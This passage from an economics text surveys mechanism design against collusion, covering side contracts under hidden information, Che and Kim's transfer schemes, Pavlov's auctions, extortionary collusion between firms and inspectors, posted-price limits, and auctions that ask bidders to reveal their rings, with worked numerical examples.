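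A fully informed group only has to raise its total payoff, but a group whose members do not know each other's values needs a mechanism of its own. Its side contract must state what the members will tell the official mechanism, and who pays whom, for every combination of values they might report to each other. No member may gain by lying to the others. The side payments must add up to zero, because nobody outside the group will contribute. Every member must expect to do at least as well by joining as by refusing.

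### Paying for a lie that costs nothing

Suppose Carol doesn't know whether Ben values the road at 100 or −100. She offers him 100 to report −100 if he is a supporter. If Ben is an opponent, he can claim to be a supporter, take the money and report −100 as he would have done anyway, so Carol's payment changes nothing. Schummer uses this pattern to explain why a bribe that works between people who know each other's values can fail as a side contract when they don't.

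| Carol's payoff | Ben values the road at 100 | Ben would lose 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | −250 | −100 |
| Carol offers 100 | −200 | −200 |
| Carol offers 51 | −151 | −151 |

If Ben is equally likely to support the road or not, offering him 100 leaves Carol 25 worse off on average. But a supporter loses only 50 by lying, so an offer of 51 is enough and leaves her 24 better off on average. She would give up on bribery only if she thought the chance that Ben supports the road was below about one in three. Not knowing Ben's value makes the bribe more expensive for her, but it doesn't always prevent it.

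Crémer's *Manipulations by Coalitions Under Asymmetric Information* (1996) studies Groves mechanisms for choosing between two outcomes. It requires a coalition's side contract to be strategy-proof, so that each member does best by being honest with the group whatever the others' values are. Schummer reports that, under this condition, some Groves mechanisms are safe from every pair, but none is safe from groups of three. However, two members of the trio can always manipulate the trio's side contract.

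This improves on the result for groups whose members know each other's values, where no efficient, strategy-proof rule withstands manipulation even by pairs. How reassuring it is depends on whether a trio would go ahead with a plan that two of its members could exploit. Safronov, whose mechanism appears below, takes Crémer's result to mean that a designer who wants to stop every coalition has to know how people's values are distributed, and even then can make honesty the best choice only on average.

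### An organiser who knows nobody's values

In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) and *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), Laffont and Martimort developed the model that most later work uses. An organiser designs a side contract to maximise two people's total payoff without knowing their values.

1. Each person learns their own value.
2. The designer announces the mechanism, and each person decides whether to take part.
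3. The organiser offers a side contract, which each person accepts or refuses.
4. If both accept, they report their values to the organiser, who chooses what they tell the mechanism and enforces the side payments. If either refuses, each plays the mechanism alone.

The stamp dealers' taxi driver did a job similar to the organiser's. Laffont and Martimort don't think every group has an organiser. They use the organiser to represent the repeated dealings through which people learn to cooperate, and to set an upper limit on what a group can enforce.

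They show that the designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms under which the organiser can do no better than propose no deal. This is because the designer could have written into the rules any outcome that a group reaches through a side contract.

The answer depends on whether the two members' values are correlated. If the values are independent, Laffont and Martimort find that the designer can prevent collusion without any loss, unless the mechanism has to treat both members alike. If the values are correlated, preventing collusion leaves the designer worse off.

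An example shows why correlation causes trouble. Suppose two residents each value a park at either 10 or 20, and there is a three-in-four chance that their values match. The town wants to charge each resident what the park is worth to them. A resident who values the park at 20 would like to report 10, so the town attaches a bet to the lower report. Anyone who reports 10 receives 5 if the other resident also reports 10 and pays 15 if the other reports 20.

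A resident whose value is 10 breaks even on this bet, since 3/4 × 5 equals 1/4 × 15. A resident whose value is 20 but who claims 10 expects to lose 10, which cancels the saving from the lower claim. The town can therefore charge each of them the full value they place on the park. This is a simple case of a method that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean described in the 1980s.

But if the residents agree to each always report 10, they both win the bet and pay only 5 each for the park. They don't need to know each other's values or pay each other, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

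Laffont and Martimort find that when values are correlated, the best rule that withstands collusion provides the wrong amount of the public good in some cases. Without collusion, even a slight correlation would be enough for full efficiency. With collusion, as the correlation goes to zero, the result approaches the best the town could do with independent values, which is inefficient. The loss nearly disappears when the correlation is almost perfect, because the town can refuse to build anything when the two reports differ, and honest reports would hardly ever differ.

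### Paying the loser

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) uses an example to show how a designer can make collusion harmless when values are independent. A buyer wants one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the job is worth more than 2 to the buyer.

In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid. Honest suppliers bid their costs, so the buyer pays the higher of the two costs, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers don't collude, no other rule is better for the buyer. If they do, they can first hold a knockout between themselves. The loser then bids 1 in the real auction, so the buyer pays 1.

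In Che and Kim's alternative, the lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder. The loser then pays the winner the winning bid, in effect acting as a prime contractor who hires the winner.

In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *θ* bids 1/2 + *θ*/3. To check this, suppose the rival follows the formula and has cost *t*. A supplier with cost *θ* can bid as if the cost were *z*, which means bidding 1/2 + *z*/3. The supplier wins if *t* is above *z*, which has probability 1 − *z*, and gains 1/2 + *z*/3 − *θ*. If *t* is below *z*, the supplier receives 2/3 from the buyer, pays the rival 1/2 + *t*/3 and keeps 1/6 − *t*/3. The average payoff is

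(1 − *z*)(1/2 + *z*/3 − *θ*) + ∫₀ᶻ (1/6 − *t*/3) d*t* = 1/2 − *θ* + *θz* − *z*²/2.

This is largest when *z* = *θ*, so the formula is the best reply to itself. Bids outside the formula's range don't help, because a bid below 1/2 is certain to win but earns less than a bid of 1/2, and a bid above 5/6 is certain to lose, just as 5/6 is. When *z* = *θ*, the payoff is (1 − *θ*)²/2, which is what the supplier would expect from a second-price auction with honest bidding, so the suppliers are equally willing to take part.

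With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier receives 0.6 and gains 0.3. The other receives 0.67 from the buyer, pays out 0.6 and keeps about 0.07.

The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers bid, so the suppliers' joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of the one who does the job. That profit is highest when the cheaper supplier does the job, which already happens without collusion. The suppliers therefore cannot gain by colluding, even if they know each other's costs.

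An informed supplier can still gain at the other's expense. If the supplier with a cost of 0.3 knew that the rival would bid 0.7, it would bid just under 0.7 instead of 0.6. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof. It relies on each supplier knowing how costs are distributed but not knowing the rival's cost.

Che and Kim point out that the buyer could get the same result by hiring a consortium of the two suppliers for a fixed 2/3 and letting them hold their own auction.

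### When the group would prefer a different outcome

The buyer and the suppliers in that example agree on who should do the job, but a designer often wants something that the group considers wasteful, such as a reserve price that sometimes leaves a painting unsold.

Suppose two bidders for a painting have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the seller's best rule is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, which brings in 5/12 on average. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) describes a version, in the style of Che and Kim, in which the seller's total revenue is constant. Each bidder pays the seller a fee of 5/24 and then either bids or stays out. If only one bids, that person gets the painting and pays their bid to the other. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the painting, and each pays their own bid to the other. If both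 stay out, nobody gets the painting. In equilibrium, bidders with values below 1/2 stay out.

The seller collects 5/12 whatever happens, so the bidders want one of them to take the painting every time. If the bidder with the higher value always got it, it would be worth 2/3 on average, leaving them 2/3 − 5/12 = 1/4 to share.

They can't make this deal if their values are hidden. A bidder with value *θ* would win with probability *θ*. For members to report their values honestly, each member's payoff must rise with their value at a rate equal to their chance of winning, as in weak cartels. A bidder with value zero expects a payoff of zero under the official rule and won't accept less from the side contract. A bidder with value *θ* must therefore get at least *θ*²/2, which averages 1/6 per bidder and 1/3 for the pair, but the pair has only 1/4.

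Every other plan also leaves the organiser short. The organiser has to reward members for honesty and still have 5/12 left to cover the fees. The seller chose its rule because it raises 5/12, the most that anybody can extract from these two bidders while rewarding honesty. Any other way of allocating the painting raises less.

Che and Kim prove that if people are risk-neutral and their values are independent, a designer can still get any average payoff that is possible without collusion, even when everyone colludes. It doesn't matter who organises the group, whose interests the organiser favours, or whether members can exchange goods afterwards.

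Their construction keeps each person's average payment the same and changes how it varies with the others' reports. Let *Tᵢ*(*θᵢ*) be the average payment that person *i* receives under the original rule after reporting *θᵢ*. The new rule pays *Tᵢ*(*θᵢ*), minus an equal share of the corresponding amounts for everyone else, plus a constant. (If the designer's own benefit varies with the decision, the rule passes that variation on to the group as well.) With two suppliers, *T*(*θ*) is (1 − *θ*²)/2, so the first supplier receives

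1/3 + (*θ*₂² − *θ*₁²)/2.

The second receives the same with the costs reversed, and the two payments always add up to 2/3.

### Sharing a large pack

Jeon and Menicucci (2005), in *Optimal Second-degree Price Discrimination under Arbitrage*, find a similar obstacle among buyers who can share what they buy. Suppose a seller offers a pack of 2 units for 10, intended for less keen buyers, and a pack of 6 for 26. A keen buyer values 2 units at 14, 4 units at 24 and 6 units at 30, and so gains 4 from either pack.

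If two keen buyers each buy the large pack, they gain 4 each. If they instead buy one pack of each size and split the 8 units, each gets 4 units for 18 and gains 6. The seller receives 36 instead of 52. This deal works even though the prices don't depend on what anybody reports.

Jeon and Menicucci make each buyer's payment depend on the other buyer's choice, while keeping average payments the same. With payments of the right form, the buyers no longer gain by coordinating their reports. A keen buyer and a less keen one still have a reason to trade, because the seller gives the less keen buyer too few units. But the more units a less keen buyer gets, the more tempting it is for a keen buyer to pretend to be less keen, so the group would have to pay keen buyers more to be honest. Jeon and Menicucci show that this extra payment would exceed the gain from the trade.

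Hagen's buyer had to offer everyone the same price and ignore their reports when facing a group whose members knew each other's values and could exchange goods. Jeon and Menicucci's seller does better by letting one buyer's report affect another's payment, but only because the buyers do not know each other's values.

### Three or more people with correlated values

Che and Kim also find that the cost of correlation mostly disappears when there are more than two people. The designer needs payments that preserve every person's incentives and add up to the right total for every combination of reports. With two people who each have two possible values, the designer has 8 payments to choose and 12 conditions to satisfy. Adding a third person with three possible values raises these numbers to 36 payments and 29 conditions.

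Che and Kim show that a solution exists for almost every distribution of values, which counting alone can't prove because some of the conditions may conflict. If there are exactly three people, the result also requires at least one of them to have more than two possible values. The designer can then choose the efficient outcome and keep the entire surplus, even if everyone colludes.

This conclusion seems too strong to apply literally. The designer has to know the exact probabilities, and when the correlation is weak, the bets have to be very large. Che and Kim warn that risk aversion or a shortage of cash would make such rules costly. The two-person problem also returns if only two of the participants collude.

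### When only some participants collude

Local building firms may collude while firms from elsewhere bid honestly. The coalition may then profit at the outside firms' expense. If the outside firms expect this, they may bid dishonestly or not bid at all.

Che and Kim's solution requires the designer to identify two people who will belong to any coalition that forms. Everyone else faces a rule under which reporting honestly is their best choice and never leads to a loss, whatever the others report. The two identified people receive whatever remains of a fixed total.

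Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl have independent costs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer suspects Ann and Bob of colluding. The average price in an honest second-price auction with three suppliers is 1/2, so the buyer pays 1/2 in total. If Carl reports the lowest cost, he does the job and receives the lower of Ann's and Bob's reported costs. Ann and Bob together receive 1/2 minus Carl's payment, so they have to pay in money if his payment exceeds 1/2.

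The buyer pays 1/2 whatever Ann and Bob do, and Carl never has a reason to lie or stay away. But Ann and Bob can reduce his profit. Suppose the costs are 0.6 for Ann, 0.8 for Bob and 0.2 for Carl. With honest reports, Carl receives 0.6. If Ann reports 0.3 instead, Carl still does the job but receives only 0.3, and Ann and Bob together gain 0.3.

If Ann and Bob know each other's costs, this lie cannot hurt them as a pair. If Carl's cost is between 0.3 and 0.6, Ann has to do the job for 0.6, but with honest reports they would have owed Carl 0.6 anyway. The job goes to the wrong supplier in this case, so the fixed total protects the buyer's budget better than it protects efficiency.

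Che and Kim leave open whether a designer can stop partial coalitions cheaply when values are correlated.

### What the group does not know about outsiders

Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation*, protects a rule against coalitions whose members know each other's values perfectly, provided they don't know the values of people outside the coalition. To reach the efficient decision, the planner uses pairwise compensation, which works like the rule described earlier for people with values of −6 or 10. Anyone whose prospects change because of a report settles the difference directly with the person who made it.

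In Safronov's example, a city can build a free park near residents 1 and 3, who are neighbours, or near resident 2. Having the park nearby is worth 8 or 20 to each resident, with equal probability. Resident 2 should get it only if it is worth 20 to them and 8 to each of the other two.

Suppose both neighbours value the park at 8. Under the pivotal rule, if they both report 20, they get the park for certain instead of half the time, and neither pays anything.

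A well-known rule by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet also fails. It pays each person the average effect of their report on everyone else and collects the money from the others in equal shares. If one neighbour reports 20, the pair's average total payoff rises from −1 to 5.5. Safronov attributes the failure to the equal shares, because people unaffected by a report still help pay for its effect on others, which a coalition can exploit.

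| Average total payoff of the two neighbours, both with value 8 | Honest reports | One reports 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −1 | 5.5 |
| Pairwise compensation | 15.5 | 13.5 |

Under pairwise compensation, the lie costs the neighbours 2. Resident 2's payoff averages 2.5 over their two possible values, whatever the neighbours report. For example, if both neighbours report 8, resident 2 gets 1.5 when their value is 8 and 3.5 when it is 20.

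Safronov proves that this works for any coalition. Every honest outsider's average payoff is fixed in advance and the payments always balance, so the coalition's average payoff is the average total value of the decision minus a constant. That total is largest when the coalition is honest.

The guarantee also makes every equilibrium efficient on average. Anybody can secure their average payoff by being honest, so nobody accepts less in equilibrium, and these averages already add up to the greatest possible total.

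As with the earlier rule, values must be independent with a known distribution, and the coalition must not learn what outsiders report. Safronov gives an example in which two people choose the size of a public good, which is set at the average of their reports. Each person's ideal size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and their loss is the square of the distance between the ideal and the chosen size. If the first person's ideal is 0.5 and they learn that the other has reported 0.8, their best report is 0.2. The planner then overestimates how much the second report has hurt the first person, so the first person owes less compensation.

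The planner also needs participants who can't quit, because people who know their values before deciding whether to take part might refuse. However, Safronov shows that if some efficient, balanced rule exists that everyone would willingly join, then under fairly general conditions the planner can make it safe from manipulation by coalitions while keeping everyone willing to join.

### Colluding before signing up

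Che and Kim assume that people agree to take part before the coalition forms. In their procurement example, two suppliers with costs of 0.9 and 0.95 would bid 0.8 and about 0.82. The winner would receive 0.8 for a job that costs 0.9, and the loser would pay 0.8 after receiving 0.67, so together they would lose 0.23. Each is willing to take part because they expect to do better on average against a rival with an unknown cost. But if they compared costs first, they would both stay away, and the buyer would have no supplier.

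Quesada, in *Modeling Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem*, finds that the timing of collusion also matters when a member, rather than an outside organiser, proposes the side contract. If members collude after agreeing to take part in the mechanism, the strategy-proof version of the designer's best rule withstands collusion. Che and Kim report that in Quesada's model the designer can no longer do as well if members collude before agreeing to take part.

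Pavlov studies bidders who can also agree on whether to take part, and compares three rules for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without collusion, each rule brings in 5/12, or about 0.417, in expected revenue.

| Seller's average revenue | No collusion | Collusion before signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Fixed fees of 5/24 each | 0.417 | 0.344 |
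| 5/9 if the painting is sold | 0.417 | 0.417 |

In the second-price auction, the colluders pay the reserve price of 1/2 in the three-quarters of cases where at least one value is above it. With fixed fees, bidders who share their values before entering stay away whenever both values are below 5/12, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. The fixed-fee rule is therefore the worst of the three against early collusion, although it is the safest against late collusion.

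Under Pavlov's rule, bidders can stay out and pay nothing. If only one bids, that bidder gets the painting and pays the seller 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the painting and pays their own bid to the other bidder, who pays the seller 5/9. In equilibrium, bidders with values of at least 1/2 bid *θ*/3 + 13/36, and the others stay out. The seller receives 5/9 with probability 3/4, so its average revenue is 5/12.

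Two bidders who knew each other's values would buy the painting only when one of them valued it at more than 5/9. This plan would also be best for the average member of a group whose members don't know each other's values, but not for every member. If the organiser proposed it and shared the proceeds equally, a bidder with a value of 1 could expect about 0.360 from accepting and 0.375 from refusing. Everyone with a value above about 0.53 would do better by refusing.

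People with low values gain from the deal and people with high values lose. The organiser can't compensate only the people with high values, because others would pretend to have high values too. Since the deal needs everyone's consent, it fails.

The seller can avoid losing revenue to collusion only if the seller would sometimes refuse to sell even without it. For two bidders with values spread evenly between *a* and *a* + 1, Pavlov finds that the seller loses nothing if *a* is at most about 0.63. If the values run from 10 to 11, the seller would average 10.33 without collusion. Colluding bidders who knew each other's values would act like a single buyer, and the best fixed price would bring in about 10.02. Pavlov's best rule with one price for everybody brings in about 10.10, so the seller recovers only about a quarter of the loss when the bidders do not know each other's values.

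Rules with different prices for the two bidders do slightly better if the bidders can't pass the painting on to each other. Pavlov also reports a later result by Che and Kim that the seller can recover everything if the bidders are alike and some stay outside the ring.

Pavlov's main results also assume that the others learn nothing about a bidder who refuses the deal. But a refusal might suggest a high value, which would change how the others bid and so what the refuser could expect. Pavlov can drop this assumption by adding an option to buy the painting immediately, at a price that makes buying almost as good as playing normally for bidders with the highest value. Pavlov concedes that the method may be of little practical use.

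### Threats inside the group

In most of these models, a member who refuses the side contract plays the mechanism alone. *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2022) instead assumes that a member with more bargaining power can threaten to send damaging reports if the other refuses.

In one model, a government buys from a firm with a private cost and hires an inspector who has some information about that cost but doesn't know it exactly. The firm knows everything the inspector knows. The government wants to use the inspector's report to limit what the firm can charge.

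Without threats, it doesn't matter to the government which of the two has more bargaining power. They would find some way to divide the gains from any deal that could make both better off, so a rule that leaves no such deal is safe.

When threats are possible, the value of hiring an inspector depends on who has more bargaining power. If the firm has more, it can take everything the inspector would have gained from the government's contract, so the inspector has no reason to do anything but approve the firm's reports. The firm also knows everything the inspector knows, so private information doesn't obstruct their deal, and the government gains nothing by hiring an inspector. If the inspector has more power, the firm's private knowledge of its cost still obstructs their bargaining, and hiring one can be worthwhile. For a single indivisible good, Mookherjee and Tsumagari show that threats always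 leave the government worse off than ordinary collusion.

They link this to two reforms that stopped organisations from choosing their own auditors. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors randomly assigned to some firms reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. When Italy began assigning municipal auditors at random in 2011, property tax collections and budget surpluses rose, especially where the risk of corruption was higher.

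Both results fit the idea that an auditor who owes the job to the firm has little bargaining power. They don't show that firms made threats, since an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even without one.

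## What can a designer do against a well-informed group that can pay its members?

Dealers who have traded with each other for years may know each other's values so well that private information no longer hinders a deal. A designer who wants full protection against such a group has to post prices in advance, without using people's reports, and the resulting loss can be large.

### The cost of ignoring bids

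Suppose a seller can copy a song for nothing, and each of *n* buyers values a copy at between 1 and *h*. Goldberg and Hartline prove that every posted-price rule, even one that draws its prices at random, sometimes earns at most 1/ln *h* of what the seller could earn by knowing every buyer's value and charging the best single price.

The proof gives all the buyers the same random value *V*, which is at least *v* with probability 1/*v* for every *v* between 1 and *h*. A buyer offered a price *p* in that range buys with probability 1/*p*, so the seller averages at most 1 from each buyer, or *n* from *n* buyers. A seller who knew *V* would charge everybody *V* and earn the benchmark, which averages *n*(1 + ln *h*). So for some value of *V*, the rule earns at most 1/(1 + ln *h*) of the benchmark, which is about 18 per cent when *h* is 100.

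A rule that uses the bids could offer each of these buyers a price equal to the highest bid among the others. This rule is strategy-proof and collects *V* from everybody, so the loss in this example comes entirely from guarding against groups.

The loss disappears in a different worst case. *Using Lotteries to Approximate the Optimal Revenue* (Goldberg and Ventre, 2013) compares revenue with the sum of all the buyers' values and proves that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than 1/(1 + ln *h*) of that sum. The proof uses independent values, so the other bids contain no information about what a buyer would pay. The paper also gives a rule that reaches this limit and withstands every coalition with side payments. The rule sells each buyer a lottery ticket that depends only on that buyer's own report. With values between 1 and 100, the tickets look like this.

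| Buyer's value | Chance of getting the song | Price of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 59% | 1.78 |
| 100 | 100% | 17.84 |

Everybody pays 18 per cent of their value. Nobody gains by choosing another ticket. Buyers who overstate their value pay more for the extra chance than it is worth to them, and buyers who understate it give up a chance worth more than the money they save. The guarantee improves if the seller knows more about the possible values. For example, when every value is either 10 or 20, a similar lottery collects two-thirds of the total.

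### Posted prices with one painting

Limited supply restricts the designer further. Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price rule can then guarantee any constant share of the greatest possible value. Suppose such a rule promised at least half of that value on average, and three people might want one painting. If one of them values it at 1 and the others at zero, that person must get it at least half the time. Under a posted-price rule, a person's chance depends only on their own report. So if all three value the painting at 1, each must still get it at least half the time, and their chances add up to at least 1.5, which is impossible with only one painting. The same argument with eleven people rules out a promise of one-tenth.

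Given this result, full protection may not be worth having for a single painting. Micali and Valiant (2008), in *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that a second-price auction for one good still gives it to the person who values it most when some bidders form a ring, as long as everyone bids rationally, because the ring has no reason to hold back its keenest member. The seller's revenue also never falls below the second-highest value among the independent bidders. A seller who cares only about getting the painting to the person who values it most would therefore do better to tolerate the ring than to post a price.

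### Making the price hard to move

Goldberg and Hartline let bids affect the price, but so coarsely that a small group can rarely change it. They call a mechanism *t*-truthful with high probability if, for any coalition of at most *t* people, the mechanism's coin flips almost always leave the coalition with no lie that would raise its total payoff.

Their rule for the song seller considers only a few prices, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each price, the seller counts the bids at or above it, rounds the count down to a coarse scale, and multiplies it by the price. The seller then charges everyone the price with the highest result.

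A fixed scale would be easy to manipulate. If the scale were the powers of 2 and exactly 1,024 people had bid at least 8, one of them could bid less and cut the rounded count from 1,024 to 512, which might lead the seller to choose a lower price. So the seller draws a random number *y* between 0 and 1 and multiplies every point on the scale by 2 to the power *y*. A count of 1,000 is then rounded down to 512 if *y* is 0, and to about 724 if *y* is 0.5.

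Suppose 1,000 people honestly bid at least 8 and five of the bidders collude. They can move the count only between 995 and 1,005, so they can change the rounded count only if a point on the scale falls in that range. The points are equally spaced in logarithms and the shift is uniform, so the chance is log₂(1,005/995), or about 1.4 per cent.

The coalition could try to affect the counts at several prices, but its total chance of success is only a small multiple of its chance at the highest of those prices. The seller will switch to half the price only if about twice as many people are willing to pay it, and five liars are half as likely to affect a count twice as large. Each further halving of the price halves the chance again. If roughly *m* people are willing to pay the highest of the lower prices that a coalition might bring about, the chance that *t* colluders can lower the price is of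 order *t*/*m*. With the doubling scales used here, Goldberg and Hartline's formula gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent for five colluders when *m* is 1,000, and 0.6 per cent when *m* is 10,000.

If the coalition can't change any such count, it can't lower the price. It could raise the price, but buyers don't want that. Each member then does best by buying the song if it is worth the price to them.

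Rounding costs the seller some revenue. With doubling scales, the rule guarantees only a quarter of what the best single price would earn, because rounding the price and rounding the count may each halve its revenue. If both scales rise in steps of 10 per cent, the guarantee improves to 83 per cent, but the five colluders' chance of affecting the count of 1,000 rises from 1.4 to 10.5 per cent.

The guarantee is also weak if the best price sells only a few copies. The seller can ignore any price with a rounded count below some number *ℓ*, which keeps the chance of manipulation at order *t*/*ℓ*, but then loses revenue when only a few buyers are willing to pay very high prices.

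A version for a seller with *k* copies works as follows.

1. The seller puts each bidder into a sample with probability 1/*k* and uses the highest bid in the sample as the price.
2. It counts the bidders willing to pay this price and rounds the count up on a randomly shifted scale.
3. If the rounded count is at most *k*, everyone can buy at this price. Otherwise the seller makes the offer to a random selection of bidders, small enough that it expects to sell at most half the copies.
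4. If too many people still accept, the seller starts again with an ordinary auction that sells to the *k* highest bidders at the next-highest bid.

A coalition of *t* people can gain only if one of them is drawn into the sample, if they can move the rounded count, or if the seller runs out of copies. The chance of any of these is of order *t*/*k*. The rule guarantees at least 1/32 of the greatest possible value on average, and this share doesn't shrink as the number of bidders grows, which no posted-price rule can achieve. The rule doesn't help the seller of one painting, because the chance of manipulation is small only when *k* is much larger than *t*.

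Manipulation rarely succeeds under these rules, but a group may still gain on average by lying. By the theorem on posted prices, only rules that ignore other people's reports prevent this. Someone who values the song at 3.99, for example, can claim to value it at 4 to make a price of 4 look more profitable than 8. If the price stays at 8, the liar loses nothing. If it falls to 4, the liar loses one cent and each partner who buys at either price saves 4, so the group has little to lose by trying.

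### Telling the seller who the partners are

As with public projects, a designer who knew the groups could treat each one as a single participant.

Suppose a seller has two identical prints. Ann values one at 10, Bob at 8, Carl at 7 and Dan at 1. Ann and Bob are partners. Under the pivotal rule, the two highest bidders each pay the third-highest bid.

| | Winners | Ann and Bob's total gain | Seller's revenue |
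|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody bids honestly | Ann and Bob | 4 | 14 |
| Bob bids zero | Ann and Carl | 9 | 2 |
| The seller treats Ann and Bob as one bidder | Ann and Bob | 10 | 8 |

In the last row, Ann and Bob together pay 8, because that is what the two prints would have been worth to Carl and Dan. Bob no longer has a reason to drop out, because Ann would then get one print for 1 and gain 9, less than the 10 she and Bob gain together. Unlike under the secret ring, the prints go to the people who value them most, and the seller earns four times as much.

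Kudva and colleagues propose identifying colluders with a machine-learning classifier trained on past auctions. The seller then sets one price for everyone, using only the bids of bidders it doesn't suspect. It goes through those bids from lowest to highest, decides after each one whether to stop, and sets a price at least as high as the last bid it used, so nobody whose bid affected the price can win. The seller offers the items to the unsuspected bidders first, then sells what is left to the suspected colluders at the same price. If the classifier labels everyone correctly, the colluders can't influence the price or the number of items left for them, and bidding honestly is best for every bidder.

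The classifier will make mistakes, but even an honest bidder whom the seller wrongly suspects has no reason to lie. Kudva and colleagues find that suspecting an honest bidder does more damage than missing a colluder, so the seller should accuse bidders sparingly. They also show that the seller can recruit more honest bidders instead of detecting colluders. In an ordinary auction of identical items, if all values come independently from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder for each colluder brings the average total value back to at least what the original bidders could have achieved without collusion.

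### Asking for the names

Chen and Micali (2012), in *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, instead ask each bidder to report a value and the names of the people in their coalition. Every coalition does best when its members report both honestly. This doesn't contradict Green and Laffont's theorem or Schummer's, because both assume that people report only their preferences.

Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, describe a rule for suppliers bidding for a contract. The equivalent rule for auctioning a painting gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the highest bid from outside their own coalition. Suppose three bidders value the painting at 10, 8 and 3, and the first two are partners. If they reveal their partnership, the first bidder wins and pays 3. If they hide it, the first bidder pays 8. They therefore do better by telling the truth, but with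 a single painting, the seller learns who is colluding and still earns only 3, the same as a secret ring would have paid in a second-price auction.

The partners would do even better if they could pass the third bidder off as a member, because then no outside bid would set the price. Fines prevent this. If one bidder names another as a partner and the other doesn't name them back, nobody gets the painting. The bidder who made the claim pays 2*t*, the other receives *t*, and the seller keeps *t*. Two partners who contradicted each other on purpose would together lose *t*.

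The amount *t* has to be large. Suppose the bidders at 10 and 8 are strangers, but the second falsely names the first. If the first bidder confirms the lie, that bidder pays 3 and gains 7. If the first bidder denies it, there is no sale and that bidder receives *t*. Telling the truth has to be the best choice even when others lie, so *t* must be at least 7. The seller therefore needs to know how high bidders' values can be and has to be able to impose fines that large.

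In *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, Deckelbaum and Micali (2017) remove both requirements for auctions of identical goods. They also prove that if the goods differ and bidders can place any value on any combination of them, no efficient rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for every coalition, whatever the rule asks bidders to report.

### What this assumes about groups

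These rules allow for coalitions whose members can exchange money and coordinate perfectly, but they assume, as Hagen notes, that each bidder belongs to one fixed coalition. A dealer who belongs to two rings with different members therefore cannot answer honestly in the form the rules require.

The assumption that coalitions are fixed is probably the more serious one, because the rule rewards people for forming them. If the bidders at 10 and 8 were strangers, they would gain 5 by becoming partners before the auction. If they also brought in the bidder at 3, the painting would cost them nothing. The rule gives groups a reason to reveal themselves but doesn't discourage them from forming, so the seller's revenue depends on some bidders staying outside.

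The seller also has to promise not to use the answers in court, or nobody would give them. Aryal and Gabrielli admit that the promise is legally and philosophically awkward, but compare it to the US Department of Justice's leniency programme for cartel members who come forward.

They estimate what the rule would have cost California on highway contracts awarded between 2002 and 2008. They worked out each firm's costs from the bids and used statistical tests to look for firms whose bidding didn't fit normal competition. The tests flagged 15 of 413 bidders, or 4 under a stricter definition. If those firms had formed one ring and reported it, the state would have paid between $34 million and $107 million more, or 1.6 to 5 per cent of its spending on the contracts. Including the economic harm of the extra taxes raises this to between 2.08 and 6.5 per cent.

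The comparison is with competitive bidding, so it overstates the net cost if these firms were already colluding. Aryal and Gabrielli argue that the right comparison is with the losses from collusion, which they can't estimate. The flagged firms may also have had innocent reasons for bidding as they did.

### Paying a group for what it knows

A coalition that has studied its rivals has information the seller could use. Micali and Valiant apply this idea to auctions of several different goods, where the pivotal rule offers no useful guarantee once even two bidders collude. They reward the coalition for revealing how the goods could be sold to bidders outside it, so the coalition brings about a reasonable result by pursuing its own interest.

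If a coalition can guess the outsiders' values to within a factor of 2, a rule that uses its knowledge secures about a quarter of the greatest possible value on average, and revenue of about a quarter of what the goods would be worth to the outsiders alone. If there is no coalition, the seller still gets at least half of what a fallback rule of its choice would deliver. The rule has to involve chance. Micali and Valiant prove that no deterministic rule can make worthwhile use of a coalition's knowledge, even if the coalition knows everybody's values exactly.

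### Planning for the worst ring

A seller may know how bidders' values are distributed but not what a ring can do. The ring's members may check on each other every week or twice a year, and fear of prosecution may rule out some schemes but not others. Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, looks for the rule that maximizes worst-case revenue over everything a ring might do.

In Wu's model, bidders meet repeatedly, so they judge a collusive scheme by their average payoffs over time. A scheme is possible if every member does at least as well on average as without it, members have no reason to lie to each other about their values, and side payments balance in the long run. The seller assumes nothing more, not even that the ring has found the scheme that suits its members best.

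The seller's best rule is to set the price it would charge a single buyer whose value was the highest in the group, and to run the ring's knockout auction itself. The bidder with the highest value buys at that price if they value the good at least that much, and the seller's rules set the payments that bidders make to compensate each other.

With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price is about 0.577. The seller earns 0.385 on average, compared with 0.417 from the best auction without collusion. Without the knockout, the seller could earn less. If the seller only posted the price and drew lots when both bidders accepted, the painting would often go to the bidder who valued it less, and honest bidders would together gain only 0.141 on average. A ring that always gave the painting to the member who valued it more could match that gain while buying only when a member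 valued it at 0.71 or more. The seller would then earn 0.283 on average.

With the knockout included, honest bidders gain 0.153. No scheme can give them more, because they already buy the painting exactly when at least one of them values it above the price, and it goes to the bidder who values it most. Any scheme that does equally well for them brings the seller the same revenue. Wu shows that if the seller is sure the ring will find its best scheme, the seller can just post the price and leave the knockout to the ring.

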